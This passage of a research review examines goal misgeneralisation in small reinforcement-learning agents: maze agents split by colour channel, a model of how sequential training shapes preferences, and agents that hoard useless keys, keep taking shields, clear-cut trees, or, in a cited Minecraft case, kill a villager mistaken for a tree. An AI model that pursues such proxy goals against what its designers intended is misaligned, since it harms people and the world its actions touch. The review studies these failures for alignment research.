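The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When the mazes instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

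A general preference for colour over shape can't explain why a green line should attract agents that a red line doesn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation starts from how the agent receives colours. Its input consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is simply red and green together. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
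|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | visible | visible | – |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | – |
| Red line | visible | – | – |
| Green line | – | visible | – |
| Blue line | – | – | visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow one, and a red line doesn't appear. An agent that relies on this channel should therefore prefer a green line to the gem, and the gem to a red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should have the reverse preferences.

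The results from the textured mazes fit this only partly, because no clear group of agents there preferred the red line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds were the cause, because their colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red and a green line. Many had only a weak preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

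If the explanation is right, an agent's choice between the red and green lines should predict its choice between the gem and the red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for a little over half of the variation in the second. Measurement noise can't explain much of the remainder, because with 1,000 levels per agent the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Agent-8894 (named after its seed) preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the gem. The paper suggests that this agent may have learned the line's shape and merely preferred green.

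Shape must matter to some of the other agents too. The gem is as visible in the green channel as the green line is, so an agent that went for anything bright in that channel would have no reason to prefer the line. An agent that does prefer the line is better described as looking for a line-shaped patch in one channel than as looking for "yellow things" or "lines". The balance between colour and shape also differs between set-ups. In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape generally mattered more.

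Another 100 agents were trained on a red line on a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to agree with each other, since only one channel showed the target. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. The choice of channel is therefore only part of what differs between seeds.

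### Equal skill and different targets

The green-line test gives the clearest example so far of capabilities and goals separating in behaviour. It compares two agents that have the same architecture and training procedure and differ only in their random seed. They are equally skilled on the same levels, where both reach an object in about 4 steps, but one goes to the green line and the other to the yellow gem.

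This doesn't establish that capabilities and goals are separate inside the agents. Two sets of heuristics could differ in the same way if one tied its movements to a pattern in the red channel and the other to the same pattern in the green channel. Reaching an object four steps away is also a very modest skill.

Agents trained with different seeds may agree in one test and still have learned different targets. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in their experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents were also fairly consistent when the alternative to the gem was a red line, but the same agents disagreed when the line was green.

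Other studies have found similar differences. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies with similar final rewards can behave differently and fail in different ways. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. On the training data, a network could be right either by checking that the brackets were properly nested or by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the two rules disagree, some networks followed one rule and some the other, depending on the network's depth, a training setting called weight decay, and the random seed.

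A third group of networks judged these unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A network can therefore retain a rule that has no visible effect until the kind of input changes.

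Patterns in the networks' attention (the part of a transformer that weighs different positions in the input) on familiar strings usually predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule. Researchers might similarly find out which target a seed has produced before the agent meets an ambiguous case. But some components that predicted the nesting rule worked against it when the network ran, so such a prediction would not show where the target is set.

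### Outliers among 512 agents

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, which leaves more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and looked for unusual cases. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

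One case in 512 is weak evidence of how common such agents are. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, and the researchers picked this agent after looking at many scores. Its behaviour is still a real property of that network, since they measured it over 1,000 levels.

Other outliers differ in how well their skill holds up when the lines appear in only one channel:

| Agent | Colour preference | Skill with single-channel lines |
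|---|---|---|
| 410 | very strong for blue | intact with a red and a green line |
| 1278 | very strong for blue | breaks down with a red and a green line |
| 2505 | none | high in every test |
| 9986 | none | much reduced |
| 2875 | strong for purple | worse than random |

Agents 410 and 1278 have the same favourite colour, but when it is absent, one goes capably to another line and the other fails. Agents 2505 and 9986 have no favourite, and they differ in the same way. The seed therefore affects both the agent's target and how far its skill depends on a particular cue, so one trained agent may be a poor guide to how separable goals and skills are in another.

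Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether frontier models could have similar outliers, and the evidence from language models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Tiny maze agents may therefore vary more than large models do. Neither study measured goals, though, and models that make similar predictions on ordinary text can still differ in rare situations.

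### Agents that lose their way

The agents that break down when one colour is removed may still navigate well but be unable to see anything to navigate to. Without that explanation, their failure would seem to be evidence against separability, because a navigation skill that could serve any target shouldn't depend on one colour.

The step counts offer a clue to what the failing agents are doing. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that 11 of the game's 15 actions do nothing in the maze. If their random agent chose among all 15, only about 26 of its 96 steps were moves, so an agent that wandered aimlessly using only the four working actions would need about 26 steps. Some agents averaged 38 steps when both objects were invisible, which puzzled the researchers, but by this estimate an agent could do that without any special search method. An agent that needs 96 steps or more, like Agent-2875, is doing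 worse than wandering and is probably stuck or going back and forth.

These agents may not search because the target was always visible in the simplified mazes they trained on. In the original mazes the line was often invisible, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents trained there may have learned a fallback, such as following the left-hand wall. Some of the loss of skill may therefore come from the simplified training. Hiding the target in some training levels would test this.

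But blindness can't be the whole explanation. Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, which it could certainly see, since white lines were its training target. An agent with the goal "reach a white line" should find two of them easier than one. A policy that turns towards wherever it detects a line might instead be drawn towards both at once, though nobody has checked this.

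The grey mazes also suggest that invisibility was not the main problem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 200 agents on grey backgrounds, where every line shows up in all three channels as either brighter or darker than its surroundings. If invisibility were the main problem, these agents should have lost less skill than those trained on black, but they lost much more.

Some agents also appear to detect lines that they don't pursue. Agents trained on a red line took it more than 80% of the time when the other object was a blue or green line. If the other line were invisible to them, they should have stepped on it in about 20% of runs, so a rate above 80% suggests they were avoiding it. The researchers think the agents may have perceived it as a wall, in which case the line affects the network by triggering its response to walls.

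*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mistake in a much larger agent, a Minecraft player with 250 million parameters. The agent normally begins by chopping down a tree. When the researchers fenced in a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, the agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes, apparently mistaking it for a trunk. When villagers were free to run away, the agent stopped targeting them. Its chopping skill is intact, but the sight of brown under green triggers it. The case is at least as much a failure of recognition as a wrong goal.

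### An experiment to tell the two apart

A first step would be to run a failing agent on the same maze with and without the red line and compare its action probabilities at every square. If the probabilities are the same, the line has no effect on what the agent does. If they differ, the agent detects the line but doesn't treat it as a target.

Neither result shows whether the agent could navigate to the line if it recognized the line as a target. To test this, researchers would have to supply the recognition from another source and leave the navigation unchanged. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, developed a suitable method for a car-racing game. They split each network into an encoder, which processes the picture, and a controller, which chooses the actions. When they joined an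 encoder trained on a red background to a controller trained on a blue one, the combined agent scored only 22. They then fitted a linear map between the two networks' activations, using pairs of pictures that showed the same situation, and the score rose to 809, close to that of agents whose encoder and controller were trained together.

In the maze, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Take the controller of an agent that fails on red lines and the encoder of one that finds them easily.
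2. Fit the map using only mazes with a yellow line, which both agents handle well.
3. Check that the combined agent still reaches yellow lines in about 4 steps.
4. Test it on red lines, with no further training.

If the combined agent also reached the red lines in about 4 steps, the failing agent's controller must already have been able to navigate, and only recognition was missing. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the map might carry over the yellow line but not the red one. Combining the agents might also hurt performance in itself, since Ricciardi and colleagues' combined agents did much worse than agents trained whole in a second game, about landing a spacecraft. Researchers could then try the edit that worked in the cheese mazes, writing the activations that a yellow line would produce into the failing agent's network at the red line's position. If the same edit led the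 agent to empty squares in mazes without a red line, but the agent still wandered or got stuck when the red line was present, the red line itself would be disrupting its navigation.

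## Agents trained on one target and then another

Most of the agents described so far learned a single task and were then tested on a few alternatives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Brown and Young trained agents to reach one coloured shape, then trained most of them to reach a second, and tested them on every pairing of 24 objects. This many tests let them check whether an agent's choices fit a stable set of preferences, and what happens to its preference for an old target when training starts to reward a new one.

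### The mazes and the objects

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid of squares. Each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, and Brown and Young discarded any maze with a free square that the agent couldn't reach. The agent and its target start on random free squares, so the agent can't use a fixed location as a cue. Each square fills 16 by 16 pixels of the network's input image, which is enough to show an object's shape. The network has 4.8 million weights and, like the CoinRun agent's, no memory.

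The training targets combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests add one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, giving 4 × 6 = 24 objects and 276 pairs. The main analysis covers 108 agents. The statistics below come from a larger set of 298, which includes agents trained with a distractor, a second object in the maze that was not the target. An agent starts the second stage of training with its weights from the end of the first.

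### Whether the choices fit a ranking

A test run can end in three ways: the agent reaches one object, reaches the other, or reaches neither. Brown and Young summarized each agent's results with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rate players. Every object gets a score *V*, and the probability that the agent takes object A rather than object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

"No object" counts as a competing object with a score fixed at 0. A negative score therefore means that the agent would fail to reach an object more often than not if it were the only one in a maze.

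Suppose an agent scores a red cross at 300, a blue cross at 100 and a green ring at −200. These invented scores imply the following results.

| Pair | Reaches the first | Reaches the second | Reaches neither | First object's share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, blue cross | 67% | 21% | 12% | 76% |
| Blue cross, green ring | 57% | 10% | 32% | 85% |
| Red cross, green ring | 81% | 5% | 14% | 95% |

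The last row follows from the other two. The odds are 3.16 to 1 for the red cross over the blue cross and 5.62 to 1 for the blue cross over the green ring. Multiplying them gives 17.8 to 1, or 95%, for the red cross over the green ring. Real choices don't have to follow this rule. If an agent preferred the red cross to the blue cross, the blue cross to the green ring, and the green ring to the red cross, no set of scores would fit its choices.

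To test how coherent the agents' choices are, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's 276 comparisons and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every comparison once. They left out near ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. In the remaining comparisons, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 21 for always predicting 50%. That 21-point difference means the preferred object took only about 71% of the successful runs in an average pair, so many of the preferences are mild.

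This is good evidence of coherent preferences outside training, since at most one of the 24 objects in a test had been the agent's current target. It is weaker evidence that the agent contains a ranking. A policy that turns towards whatever most activates its cross detector or its red detector would also produce choices that fit a set of scores very well. The scores also average over many mazes, which hides any effect of the layout. The cheese-seeking mouse's choices depended strongly on where the cheese was, and a single average score for cheese would not have revealed that.

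### What remains of the first target

Some features carry over to new objects much more than others. An agent trained only on a red cross strongly prefers crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly prefers red objects and has only a weak preference for diamonds. Shape generally has more influence than colour, and the cross has the most. Black has the least, probably because the walls are also black. Agents trained on black targets generalize by shape instead.

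An agent's first target still influences its preferences after it has trained on a second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had also come to value crosses. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents without distractors by comparing pairs of training histories that differed in one feature of the first target. Agents whose first target had a given feature valued that feature much more at the end of training than agents whose first target had a different one.

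When the two targets share a feature, the agent comes to value that feature more, which interferes with learning the new feature. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross ends up valuing red more, but it values crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the two targets therefore matters when they share a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when they don't.

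These results count against a simple version of internal separation, in which the network stores its current goal in one place and training overwrites it. An agent built that way would stop pursuing blue diamonds once it had learned to pursue red crosses. The results fit a policy that is drawn to several targets with different strengths, which could be stored as one list of weights or as separate responses.

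### A model of how training shapes preferences

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their model, *latent policy gradients*, imitates policy gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning they used, but adjusts 10 numbers instead of 4.8 million. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of 10 features, four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 for everything else.
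2. Give the object the value v = φ · S**w**. Here **w** is the list of 10 numbers that training changes, and S is a fixed 10 by 10 table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others.
3. Turn values into choices. In a maze with objects A and B, the probabilities of reaching A, B and neither are in the ratio e^(v_A) : e^(v_B) : 1.
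4. Simulate the first stage of training by repeatedly adjusting **w** to increase p + τ·h(p), where p is the probability of reaching the target and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how undecided the agent is.
5. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from the **w** that the first stage produced.

The term τ·h(p) keeps the values from growing forever. Without a distractor, p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and the derivative of the quantity in step 4 with respect to p is 1 − τv. Learning therefore stops when the target's value reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that value is 1.43, at which the agent reaches a lone target 81% of the time.

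The same calculation shows what training on a target *g* does to the value of any object *x*:

new v(x) = old v(x) + (1/τ − old v(g)) · K(x, g) / K(g, g).

K(x, g) measures how similar x and g are for learning, and equals φ(x) · SSᵀφ(g). The middle factor is how far the target's value still is below 1/τ. If an agent already values the new target highly because of a familiar feature, it has little left to learn, and the new feature gains little. Brown and Young compare this to *blocking* in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

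The fitted similarities make it possible to work through a case. They are 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself and 3.500 for diamond with itself. Between different features, they are −0.414 for red and cross, 0.352 for red and diamond, and −0.792 for cross and diamond. The similarity of a red cross to itself is then 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57. The cross accounts for (8.882 − 0.414) / 12.57 of this, or 67%, so it receives two-thirds of whatever value the agent learns to place on red crosses. If all values start at zero and each stage runs until learning stops, the results are:

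| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Training on the red cross then has to add only 0.83, compared with 1.43 for a fresh agent. The value of red rises further, the diamond keeps almost all its value, and the cross ends up at 0.36 instead of the 0.97 it would reach in a fresh agent. Offered a cross and a diamond of the same colour, this agent would slightly prefer the diamond, even though its latest training was on crosses. Using the fitted starting values, which are somewhat below zero, changes the numbers in the table, but the old shape still keeps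 its value and the new one gains less than it would in a fresh agent.

The similarities also show that the agents' learned values don't follow an observer's category of "diamond". Training on filled diamonds makes agents value circles (1.277) but has almost no effect on how they value hollow diamonds (−0.003), which are more closely related to rings (0.729). At this resolution, whether a shape is filled seems to affect these networks' values more than whether it has corners.

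### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 in table S, plus τ and a common starting value for **w**. Brown and Young fitted them to about 82,000 test results, 276 for each of the 298 agents. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes exactly match the observed frequencies.

| Predictor | Numbers fitted | Average error |
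|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for the three outcomes | 0 | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last stage of training | 57 | 0.204 |
| Model in which features don't affect each other | 12 | 0.177 |
| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 57 | 0.153 |
| Full model | 57 | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| Object scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 7,152 | 0.092 |

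The full model gives almost four-fifths of the improvement that 7,152 separate scores give, and it never uses an agent's own behaviour to set that agent's values. The model that uses only the last stage does much worse, which confirms that early targets matter. Ignoring the order of the targets hardly increases the average error, so order matters less than the striking cases suggest.

Predicting choices after new kinds of training is a harder test. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of two-stage agents, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming that every choice was equally likely. Accounting for the order of training helped more here, as the model that ignored it had an error of 0.202. A model fitted only to agents without distractors predicted those with distractors about as well as it predicted anything,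 with an error of 0.154. The rule for how values change therefore seems to hold for kinds of training it wasn't fitted to, at least in these mazes.

Some of the remaining error comes from adding a colour value to a shape value. Scoring each object separately works better, so some agents probably value a red cross slightly more or less than red plus cross. The random seed may account for more of the error. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and their model predicts identical preferences for any two agents with the same history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents all had the same history but still split over which colour they followed. Brown and Young argue that their many related histories partly substitute for repeated seeds, which is fair for average patterns but doesn't show how much an agent's preferences would change if it were retrained with a different seed.

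### When the agent reaches neither object

The scores are less useful for measuring skill. Brown and Young report that agents typically don't pursue most objects and the average score is negative. If two objects each had a score of −100, the agent would reach neither in 47% of runs. Agents that had trained on more different features pursued more objects, but many test runs must still have ended without the agent reaching anything.

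The history model identifies the preferred object in 87.71% of clear comparisons when all three outcomes count, but in only 79.03% when runs that reached neither object are left out. Leaving those runs out can turn near ties into clear comparisons, because a small difference between two rare outcomes becomes a large difference in their shares, but it can't change which object the model ranks higher. The drop in accuracy therefore also suggests that failed runs were common enough to affect many pairs. The 79.03% figure is the fairer one to compare with the 89.73% from the agents' own scores, because those scores compare only the two objects.

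An agent may reach neither object because it doesn't pursue them, doesn't recognize them as objects, or gets lost. All three count as low value in the scores. If an agent reaches a lone green ring in 20% of runs, the formula gives the ring a score of about −241, whether in the other 80% the agent ignores the ring or heads for it and gets stuck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's separate count of steps avoids part of this problem.

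Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing an agent isn't enough to separate what it wants from how well it plans, and that doing so also requires normative assumptions. The assumption in Brown and Young's model is that agents choose in proportion to e^v. This makes the values easy to calculate, but it also means assuming that an agent doesn't want an object it misses.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that would help. It measures an agent's capabilities in controlled settings, works out the best an agent with those capabilities could do, and compares this with what the agent does. In the coloured-shape mazes, researchers could run an agent twice in the same maze, once with a green ring and once with its training target on the same square. If the agent reached the target but not the ring, it could manage the route, so the ring's low score would mean that the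 agent wasn't attracted to the ring or didn't recognise it.

Distinguishing those two requires looking inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for a language model in a grid world. The researchers decode the model's map of the grid from its activations, then check whether its moves make sense given that map, because an agent that misses its goal may still be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. This check would be particularly useful for black objects here, which an agent could easily mistake for walls.

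### Whether the network contains the weights

Like the flight-booking assistant, the history model keeps a list of weights separate from everything else, but its weights are part of a description of the agents, not part of the agents themselves. Brown and Young chose this layout before fitting anything, so the model's success doesn't show that the network has the same layout.

The model predicts the agents' preferences fairly well, even though it contains no maze, walls or movement. If those preferences depended heavily on how the agents had learned to get around, it would predict them badly. Goals and skill are therefore separable as descriptions, because someone can state what these agents tend to go for in a few numbers, without mentioning how they get there. But all the agents learned in mazes of the same kind, which probably left them with similar skills, and leaving out something that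 hardly varies does little harm to a model's predictions.

A set of heuristics would pass the same test. Suppose a network has learned a separate way of moving towards things with each training feature, and the strongest response determines what it does. Its preferences would follow the strengths of the responses, and training would strengthen a shared response before building a new one, as the formula predicts. Yet every part of the network that encoded the goal would also encode some of the skill. Brown and Young note that their findings also resemble known effects in network training, such as *gradient starvation*, in which an easily learned feature earns the reward and leaves little pressure to learn others. That effect also occurs in ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't require anything like a goal.

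Brown and Young did not change their agents' activations or weights to find the part that sets the target. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* shows one way to do this, by transplanting weights. When the researcher retrained the Craftax agent five times on the same reward with different environment seeds, many of the same weights changed each time, which suggests that the changes were due to the task rather than chance.

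Brown and Young's agents would allow a sharper version of this test. Researchers could take an agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross, and add the weight changes from the second stage of training to an agent trained only to reach a black ring. If the second agent then went to red crosses as efficiently as it had gone to black rings, the changes would encode the new target in a form that another agent's existing skill could use. For a fair test, both networks would have to start from the same initial weights, because otherwise the same weight could play a different role in each.

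Such a test might not find a separate part for each feature. In the key-collecting agent of *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, activity in the shared channels changed over time in nearly the same way for every object, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96.

### What the second stage shows about skill

The second stage of training retargets the agent, so it is also evidence about general skill. Brown and Young write that an agent's reward often drops when the target changes and then recovers rapidly. In some cases the reward doesn't drop, because the new target has a feature that the agent had already learned to pursue.

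We would expect the rapid recovery if the agent could still navigate around walls and only had to learn which object to approach. The single-stage agents are the necessary comparison because they start as fresh networks. The ratio of training steps that the two groups need to reach the same reward would be a simple measure of the head start. Pairs of targets without a shared feature would be the most informative, because a shared feature lets an agent succeed without changing its target much.

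Guidance from a policy trained on one target can slow an agent's learning of another. *Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Goal-conditional Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports on an agent that learned to find a bathtub in a simulated home with some guidance from a policy for finding another object. A policy for finding the shower helped most. Policies for finding a bed or a toaster made learning slower than it was without guidance, because they steered the agent to the wrong room. These results are preliminary and averaged over three runs, and they don't show that the toaster-finding agent was bad at navigating. Even an agent that could navigate to any object would hinder the search for a bathtub if it kept heading for the toaster. The guidance passed on both the old policy's skill and its destination, whereas further training of the same network can change the destination.

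Even a large head start on the second target in Brown and Young's mazes would be evidence for only a limited kind of generality. As in the cheese mazes, every target is something to walk to, and a policy that turns towards whatever activates certain detectors could learn a new target quickly by changing those detectors.

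## Agents that keep gathering keys, taking shields or following a guide

Some of Brown and Young's agents kept going to blue diamonds because reaching one had once earned a reward. In four other experiments, an agent keeps doing something that was useful in training after it stops being useful. Two of them involve keys and shields, which never earned a reward themselves and only helped the agent get one. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. They expect agents to pick up such intermediate goals because these are often simpler than the real goal and come up more frequently.

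An agent that keeps taking a useful step may have adopted that step as a goal and now pursue it with whatever skill it has, or it may have a habit that a familiar cue triggers. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in most situations, so the informative cases are those where the cue appears but acting on it no longer serves the supposed goal.

### Keys that open nothing

Following Barnett's 2019 suggestion, Langosco and colleagues adapted the game Heist into a maze with keys and chests. When the agent touches a key, the key goes into its inventory, which appears as key icons in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests.

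The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key is worth one reward, so the agent should collect them all. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are worth nothing. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Hoarding keys delays opening chests, but with the same discount as in CoinRun, a 50-step delay lowers a chest's value by only about 5%. If both kinds of maze offered the same number of rewards, delay can't be the main reason for the drop, and the agent must have left chests unopened.

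Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the key icons in its own inventory display, even though a chest was still unopened. The icons represent keys the agent already has, so pursuing them would not serve a goal of having keys. The error better fits a habit of moving towards things that look like keys.

A goal could still explain this behaviour if the agent pursues keys and mistakes the icons for keys in the maze, much as the Minecraft player apparently mistook a villager for a tree and punched it. But the icons are also the agent's only evidence that it can open a chest, since its network, like the CoinRun agent's, has no memory. If the agent does use them that way, it treats the same icon as a key it has when it opens a chest and as a key it has yet to collect when it pursues the icon. That is easier to understand if the agent is a bundle of heuristics than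 if it has a single belief about where the keys are.

The lack of memory also explains why the agent doesn't give up. As long as the picture stays the same, its action probabilities do too, however often it has failed. The attraction to the icons is evidence against planning, but the persistence isn't, because an agent that planned its route afresh from each frame would get stuck in the same way. The attraction probably did little harm in training, where chests were plentiful and the display emptied as the agent used its keys. In the test mazes, surplus keys stay on display after the agent has collected all the keys in the maze.

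The agent's hoarding of keys fits both explanations equally well. Its movement toward the key icons in the inventory display favours the habit, although Langosco and colleagues don't say how often this happened. A simple check would be to move the display to another corner. If the agent followed the icons there, the sight of a key would be enough to attract it.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

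In Monster Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues designed, the agent moves around an open 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point each time it collides with one, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. A shield earns no points when picked up but can be worth more than an apple. In one run that Shah and colleagues illustrate, the agent lost 4 points in three steps before it picked up a shield and destroyed a monster.

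The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Some monsters almost always survive the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely saw a grid without monsters. In the test, trained agents often destroyed every monster long before the episode ended.

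The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they went for apples and picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random would. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples, although they could see that the monsters were gone. They still collected some apples, and Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a range from preferring shields only when monsters are present, which is the intended behaviour, to always preferring shields.

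The figures for each training length are averages over eight agents (ten random seeds without the best and the worst), so an intermediate result could mean that some agents switched to apples and others never did. The captions to Shah and colleagues' videos suggest otherwise, because they describe the 25-step agent as one that "doesn't switch completely".

Shah and colleagues call the wrong goal "collect apples and shields". This describes what the agents do, but almost any mixture of the two would fit it. The habit explanation does slightly better, though it doesn't predict the exact mixture either. Shields were worth having in nearly every situation these agents met, so training did little to make their response to shields depend on monsters, and we would expect it to continue without monsters.

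A better test would put a shield and an apple at equal distances from the agent, with monsters nearby, far away or absent. If the agent assigned fixed values to shields and apples, its preference would be the same in all three cases. If its preference for shields varied with the monsters but never disappeared, that would suggest a response that the training context strengthens.

These agents could clearly have done what their designers intended. They ate apples in training and in the test, and an agent that can walk to a shield on an open grid can walk to an apple. Because this is so easy, the case provides little evidence about how robust skills are. Dodging monsters is the hardest thing the agents learned, and they no longer need to do it when the wrong preference shows.

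This example also provides little evidence of how often such failures occur. In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the examples had needed. Rohin Shah replied that the team had chosen the mechanism for this example in advance and adjusted the setup quite a bit before getting relatively clean results.

### Cutting down the last tree

Tree Gridworld is the world in which Shah and colleagues' agent fells nearly all the trees before it learns to cut sustainably. There is no separate test, because the agent learns all the time, on a grid of 10 by 10 squares that never resets. It earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down. At most ten trees can stand at once. With *n* trees standing, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

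r = max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11).

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Cutting from nine trees to one slows regrowth by about 70%, and cutting the last one almost stops it. Sustainable cutting therefore mostly means never taking the last few trees.

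The agent starts out moving at random and rarely hits a tree, so at first any improvement at cutting earns it more reward. Then it becomes good enough to clear the grid, and does so in most of the 256 copies of the world it learns from, so its own progress takes it out of distribution. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

To find out what the agent had learned at each stage, Shah and colleagues measured its *affinity* for trees. They froze the policy, put it in a 200-step episode with *n* trees in random places, and replaced every tree as soon as the agent cut it. The affinity is

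(agent's score − random policy's score) / (greedy policy's score − random policy's score),

where the greedy policy always goes for trees. If a random policy cut 4 trees, the greedy one 40 and the agent 22, the agent's affinity would be 0.5. Shah and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each number of trees from one to ten.

Around the time of the collapse, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. By the time the forests recovered, its affinity at those numbers had dropped to nearly zero. At the end of training, its affinity was near zero for up to six trees and rose sharply from seven upwards. Most copies of the world then had between six and nine trees.

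The agent evidently still knew how to cut trees, since it did so when there were seven or more. Its low affinity with fewer trees is harder to interpret, because a random walker scores zero and an agent that deliberately avoided trees should score below zero. The agent might therefore have lost some of its ability to reach trees on a sparse grid. But a tree is hardly more difficult to reach when there are six than when there are seven, so a loss of ability can't explain such a sharp step, and the change was mainly in when the agent used its skill.

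The affinity test also shows that the agent's restraint depends on the number of trees on the grid, not on the effect of cutting them. Every tree in the test grew back at once, so sparing trees served no purpose, but the agent still spared them. The test is a little unfair, because the agent's weights were frozen and it had never encountered trees that regrow immediately. Still, the rule "cut when there are at least seven trees" predicts its behaviour in both settings, while the goal of a lasting supply of wood predicts it only in the first.

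The earlier, destructive phase can also be explained without a wrong goal. The agent had learned to go to trees and cut them, and had not yet experienced what happens when there are none. It is accurate to say that its goal in that phase was to cut trees as fast as possible, but this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the habit alone. This analysis relies mainly on one training run, which Shah and colleagues picked at random, though they saw the same pattern with other seeds.

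### Following a guide into penalties

The fourth agent is much more capable. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular circular order, in either direction, but isn't told the order. It gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 point for each correct sphere after that. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses 1 point and continues as if that sphere were its first.

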